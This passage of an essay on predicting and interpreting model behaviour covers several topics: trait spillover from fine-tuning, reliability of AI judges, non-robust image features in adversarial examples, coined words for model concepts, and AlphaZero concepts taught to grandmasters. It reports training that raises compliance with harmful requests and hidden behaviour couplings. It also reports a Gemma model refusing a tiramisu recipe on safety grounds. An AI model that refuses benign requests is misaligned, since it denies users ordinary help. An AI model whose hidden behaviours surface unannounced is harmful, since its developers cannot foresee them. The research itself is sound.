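The formula includes people's associations with a trait only if those associations show up in the model's answers, and a model can learn other associations. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training on documents can tie two behaviours to the same character, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. A developer who hasn't seen the documents has no reason to expect the link.

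### Changes that nobody thought to measure

One could object that people chose the 24 traits and the 16 failures, and wrote or approved the judges' instructions. If cooperation training also changed something that none of those traits covers, the study would have missed it, however large the change.

Some evidence suggests that the traits miss part of how a model changes. In an earlier version of the spillover study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of a Qwen base model, each on a different trait, and measured how the average activations on neutral prompts had shifted. About half the size of each shift lay along one direction common to all of them. After the researchers removed that direction, traits that had behaved like opposites were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of the six groups of traits they had found in behaviour, only one reappeared in the activations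 more clearly than chance would explain. An average over 50 prompts is a crude measure, so this doesn't prove that the models changed in ways the traits miss, but it remains quite possible that they did.

The choice of judge is easier to check. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored about 547,000 answers using the criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. The share they counted as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%, so how unsafe a model is depends on the criteria. Yet the rates on the two topics still lay close to a straight line. They also found roughly straight lines, flatter for later layers, in a reading-comprehension task that they marked against reference answers, without a judge.

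In the spillover study, a second AI judge rescored 1,200 answers and agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.92 overall, but as low as 0.69 for one trait). Both judges followed the same instructions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that people would agree with the scores. The researchers only spot-checked whether people did.

The objection is therefore much stronger against reassuring results than against alarming ones. A rise in compliance with harmful requests is a valid finding whatever else changed in the model, but a developer who finds no change in any of the 24 traits still doesn't know whether other traits changed. Averages over the list, such as the finding that spillover was a quarter of the intended change, would also be different for another list.

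A developer can reduce the problem by keeping all the answers from before and after training and asking someone who hasn't seen the results to propose new traits to score. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar test for forecasters: leave some failures out of the training and see whether the method still flags datasets that cause them. Either test can expose a poorly chosen list, but both find only changes that someone can describe well enough for a judge to score, and only if the prompts gave those changes a chance to appear.

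## Features for which people have no word

Networks also rely on patterns that nobody had described, because nobody had noticed them. Early evidence came from adversarial examples, which are barely altered images that change a classifier's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the small changes add or remove patterns that help to predict what a photograph shows. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

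### Learning from the wrong labels

With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose one feature scores 0.8 and another 0.3, and an attacker can lower either score by 0.5. The first falls to 0.3 and still points to the right class, but the second falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong one, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both. The attacker may make only changes that people barely notice, so which features count as non-robust depends partly on human eyesight.

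The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers built one dataset to contain only robust features:

1. They trained a classifier to resist attacks by attacking it throughout its training.
2. For each photograph, they took another one at random and adjusted its pixels until the resistant classifier's internal response to it nearly matched its response to the first.
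3. They gave the adjusted photograph the first one's label.

A new network trained in the ordinary way on this dataset classified 85.4% of normal test photographs correctly, and 48.2% under a mild attack. A network trained the same way on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 4.5%. Changing only the data had made the network much harder to fool, but somewhat less accurate on normal photographs. Networks trained on a control dataset, built in the same way from an ordinary classifier, had almost no resistance (0.8%).

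The second dataset is the more surprising one:

1. They chose a new label for each photograph, either at random or by moving one place down a fixed list, so that every cat became a "deer".
2. They altered the photograph very slightly, until an ordinary classifier gave it the new label.
3. They saved the altered photograph with the new label.

To a person, this looks like a collection of ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with nine groups of animals from ImageNet, a larger collection.

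| Training data | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on ImageNet animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Anyone who described the shifted dataset as "cats labelled as deer, and so on" would expect a network trained on it to call cats deer. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of the test photographs and the correct label to 43.7%. Guessing would score about 10%. When the researchers used the resistant classifier to make the alterations, the human description predicted the trained network's labels much better. The network then gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%.

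A network that relied on the visible content of the shifted dataset would get every class wrong, so this network must have learned the right answers from the tiny alterations. The patterns that turned a cat into a "deer" must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer. The 43.7% score is stronger evidence than the 63.3% score, even though it is lower, because with random labels the alterations may have leaked a little visible information about the new class, whereas with shifted labels the visible features pointed to a wrong class.

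Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation of them can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That is a little too strong for someone who only wants to predict the model's answers. The explanation "It recognises deer by their shape" could be incomplete and still predict a classifier's answers on nearly all ordinary photographs. Its predictions fail when the visible shape and the invisible pattern point to different answers, which rarely happens unless someone arranges it.

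### Attacks that add no pattern

The experiment has held up, but it doesn't explain every adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. To find out how often an attack uses a pattern from the data, they then trained four more networks for each one they attacked, differing only in their random starting point. An alteration that adds a pattern useful for recognising deer should affect these networks too, while one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network should barely affect them.

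The successful attacks were of both kinds. When the attacker could change each pixel's colour values by at most 3 steps on a scale of 255, 39.6% of successful attacks moved the sister networks less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes. With 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues call the quirks "adversarial bugs". They confirmed an earlier finding, which Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged, that networks learn almost nothing from a dataset of such bugs. Networks trained on bugs with random labels classified 11.3% of normal photographs correctly, and those trained on bugs with shifted labels classified 7.8% correctly. Bugs are also fragile. In one test, small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label for about 86% of the photographs with bugs, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label 95% of the time.

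Naming a bug is of little use to a tester because the bug affects one network, rarely appears in ordinary photographs, and disappears if the photograph shifts slightly. A non-robust feature recurs across photographs and networks, so a tester could use it to predict other cases.

The supposedly robust dataset needs a bigger correction. With changes of up to 8 steps, a network trained to resist attacks was right 61.6% of the time, but a network trained on the robust dataset was right only 2.0% of the time. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks also moved the sister networks, which suggests that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features. They argue that a network's features depend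 on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset. A developer therefore can't remove an unwanted feature just by filtering the data through a network that doesn't use it.

"Patterns that people can't see" may also be an exaggeration. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images, although many were meaningless patterns rather than lightly altered photographs. People can apparently tell something about how a computer will label an image even when they don't see it that way themselves.

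### Does an unfamiliar feature deserve suspicion?

Buckner argues that these results reopen Goodman's riddle. He points out that Quine's appeal to evolution gives us a reason to trust the categories that come naturally to us, but no reason to distrust all the others. Quine himself expected mature sciences to keep whatever predicates worked best.

Unlike grue, non-robust features have a record of success. Networks trained on the altered photographs with shifted labels correctly classified 44% of CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected separately, and those trained with random labels correctly classified 55%. The patterns were therefore projectible at least a little beyond their original source. Buckner's example of birds with four kinds of colour receptor may be a better comparison than grue. Plumage that looks dull to us can have strong contrasts for such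 a bird. Those contrasts are real, and someone who ignored them would struggle to explain which mates the birds choose.

The question matters for science because a network might predict something important from features that no scientist can grasp. Buckner's example is AlphaFold, which beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 proteins in its first competition to predict how proteins fold. Buckner speculates that networks may predict folding by detecting "interaction fingerprints" spread across the whole protein chain.

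### Lens flares and other artefacts

Buckner suggests that a pattern that helps with prediction, and so isn't random noise, may be an artefact rather than a property of the thing in the picture. The instrument or the method of processing creates an artefact as it interacts with the world. A lens flare, for example, gives reliable information about where the light is and how strong it is, but most of its appearance comes from the lens, so someone who takes it for an object in the scene will make mistakes.

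The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, and back again half a cycle later, the sum of the first n waves is

Sₙ(x) = (4/π) · [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1)].

Just after the jump, this sum rises too high. With 5 waves it peaks at about 1.18, at x ≈ 0.31. With 125 waves the peak is much closer to the jump, at x ≈ 0.013, but still about 1.18 high. However many waves one adds, the peak helps someone who wants to find where the signal jumps but misleads someone who wants to know how high the signal is.

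Buckner proposes three ways to find out whether a strange feature is an artefact:

- Trace its origin. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to the step size of one of the network's operations, and could then reduce them.
- See whether different methods agree. A feature that turns up in networks with very different designs is less likely to come from any one design. But a tester has to know which design choices could create the artefact in order to vary them, so this test depends on the first.
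- Intervene on the feature. While living in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras only when cycling through one particular forest in bright sunshine. An aura predicted the forest perfectly, but taking medicine for it wouldn't have changed the trees. If changing a protein's "fingerprint" let scientists produce the fold they wanted, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is real.

Some of this evidence exists for non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the dataset with shifted labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from this dataset. Results from the sister networks also agree, but those networks share a design and training data, so they could all have the same artefact.

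These tests check whether a feature belongs to the world. A tester who wants to predict a model has to apply them to the model instead, and the results can differ. Suppose a classifier labels photographs "sunny" whenever they contain a lens flare. Painting a flare onto a photograph of a cloudy day doesn't change the weather, so the flare fails the intervention test as a feature of the scene. But the flare does change the label, so the tester's explanation has to mention it. Agreement across methods also matters less. If no other classifier responds to flares, a meteorologist has a reason to ignore them, but the tester still needs them to predict this classifier. A feature that is an artefact, like the ruler in the mushroom photographs, can therefore be the right one for predicting a model.

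### Coining a word

If a model uses a category that people lack, one option is to name the category. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. A good new word, such as "doomscrolling", is general enough to be worth reusing and specific enough to be informative. Calling the sentiment neuron's concept "sentiment_M" (M for "machine") would also avoid implying that it is the same as the human concept of sentiment.

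The proposal includes a way to teach a language model such a word by training only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word:

1. Add a new word w to the vocabulary, with an embedding E_w that starts out random or as a copy of another word's.
2. Collect prompts x that use the word, such as "Give me a w answer". Pair each with a preferred reply y_c that fits the intended meaning and a rejected reply y_r that doesn't.
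3. Adjust E_w to minimise the average of a loss L(x, y_c, y_r), which falls as the preferred replies become more likely relative to the rejected ones. Leave every other parameter of the model alone.

Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture one of a Gemma model's own categories in a new word. They had the model write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, the model refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so the word reflected something about how the model grades. The effect was modest, as the model gave answers that were "extremely" the new word an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared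 with 3.2 for the opposite.

### Asking for a "lack" answer

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly in an October 2025 follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and then asked the model what the words meant. They trained one word on single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms of it, the model suggested "absence", "no" and, more oddly, "lack".

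The researchers check a suggestion like this by "plug-in evaluation", which means replacing the new word with the suggested one and seeing whether the model behaves in the same way. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even stronger in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained with the new word. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people would think unrelated to the new one but that has a similar effect on models.

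Two details make the result more convincing. The model also offered "record" as a synonym, but that word didn't shorten its answers at all, so the test can reject a synonym the model proposes. And "lack" was already in the vocabulary, so its effect on Gemini must have existed before any new embedding was trained. Training a new embedding shows that one can steer a model towards short answers, but not that the model already had a category for them. Still, "a lack answer" might suggest to a person an answer with something missing, so the link isn't completely alien.

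This is a small example of a surprising connection that helps predict the model's behaviour. Someone who saw the word "lack" in a prompt would have no reason to expect a short reply unless they had read the study.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

The new words that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained mostly stood for things people already have words for, such as "short" or "flattering". AlphaZero is a better place to look for unfamiliar concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players did not already have.

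They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations. Let z⁺ₜ be its activations at step t of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ₜ its activations at the same step of a worse one. The researchers looked for a direction v that separates the two throughout:

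minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Minimising ‖v‖₁ favours directions that involve few units. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality is the other way round.

This gave far too many candidates, so they applied two filters. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. After studying some of these positions, the student had to do better on others than a student that had studied random positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Then they kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from games between strong human players, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. The second filter is an imperfect test of novelty, since players might know an idea that seldom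 appears in their games.

The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of the game. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
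| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

If we treat the test as predicting AlphaZero's moves, this removes about 29% of the errors, which is good for so few examples. It may understate what the grandmasters learned. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They were looking for the best move, which isn't quite the same as guessing AlphaZero's.

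The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but that seems too small. If eight rises, three ties and two falls add up to a net gain of 11 whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain is still more than chance would easily explain, though not by nearly as much. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although it had that control for the machine students. The players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers doubt this because top players look for unusual ideas anyway, but a control group would have settled the question.

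The concepts are less alien than "machine-unique knowledge" suggests. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and would then retreat it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Chess players have words for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen. They were surprised by the combination, and that AlphaZero would break the usual rules about protecting the king and valuable pieces. To some extent, then, the players had the right categories but misjudged which ones AlphaZero would prioritise.

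### Wouldn't a long description do?

Hewitt and colleagues defend coining new words. They accept that a long enough description in existing words may exist for any concept, but say it would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant each time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat".

The follow-up study gives some evidence on this. The researchers asked Gemma a series of questions about each new word, had a stronger model summarise the replies in a paragraph, and used that paragraph as a prompt in place of the word. The scores below show what share of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each method reproduced.

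| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For most of these behaviours the objection is right, since the description does about as well as the word, as expected when the behaviour started out as an English instruction. The table also overstates how well the descriptions do, because the test measures only the intended trait. For wrong answers, the description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies score highly for wrongness, but they are probably not the kind of wrong answer in the training examples.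 A fairer test would check whether the two prompts produce similar replies, not just equally wrong ones.

One of the trained words comes closer to naming a category that people lack. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained it on answers that a Gemini model considered more probable than a reference answer. With the new word in the prompt, 66.7% of the model's answers met this criterion, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. "More probable according to Gemini" describes the category exactly, in ordinary words, but a person who knows this description and reads two answers often can't tell which fits it better.

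The same goes for the patterns in the altered photographs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a formula could in principle specify exactly how a non-robust feature depends on them. A computer could apply the formula, but nobody could apply it by eye. The grandmasters, by contrast, could apply some of AlphaZero's concepts to new positions although nobody had named or described them. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words, and could describe one only as roughly about manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

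A category helps with prediction only if someone can recognise new cases of it in advance. People may be able to learn this from examples, as they partly did in chess, or another program may have to do the measuring. The study of new words tested whether models could act on the descriptions, not whether people could use them to predict the model. A direct test would show people a few dozen replies produced with the new word and ask them to pick out others like them from a mixed set. A second group would do the same task with only the long description. If the second group did as well as the first, the tester wouldn't need a new word.
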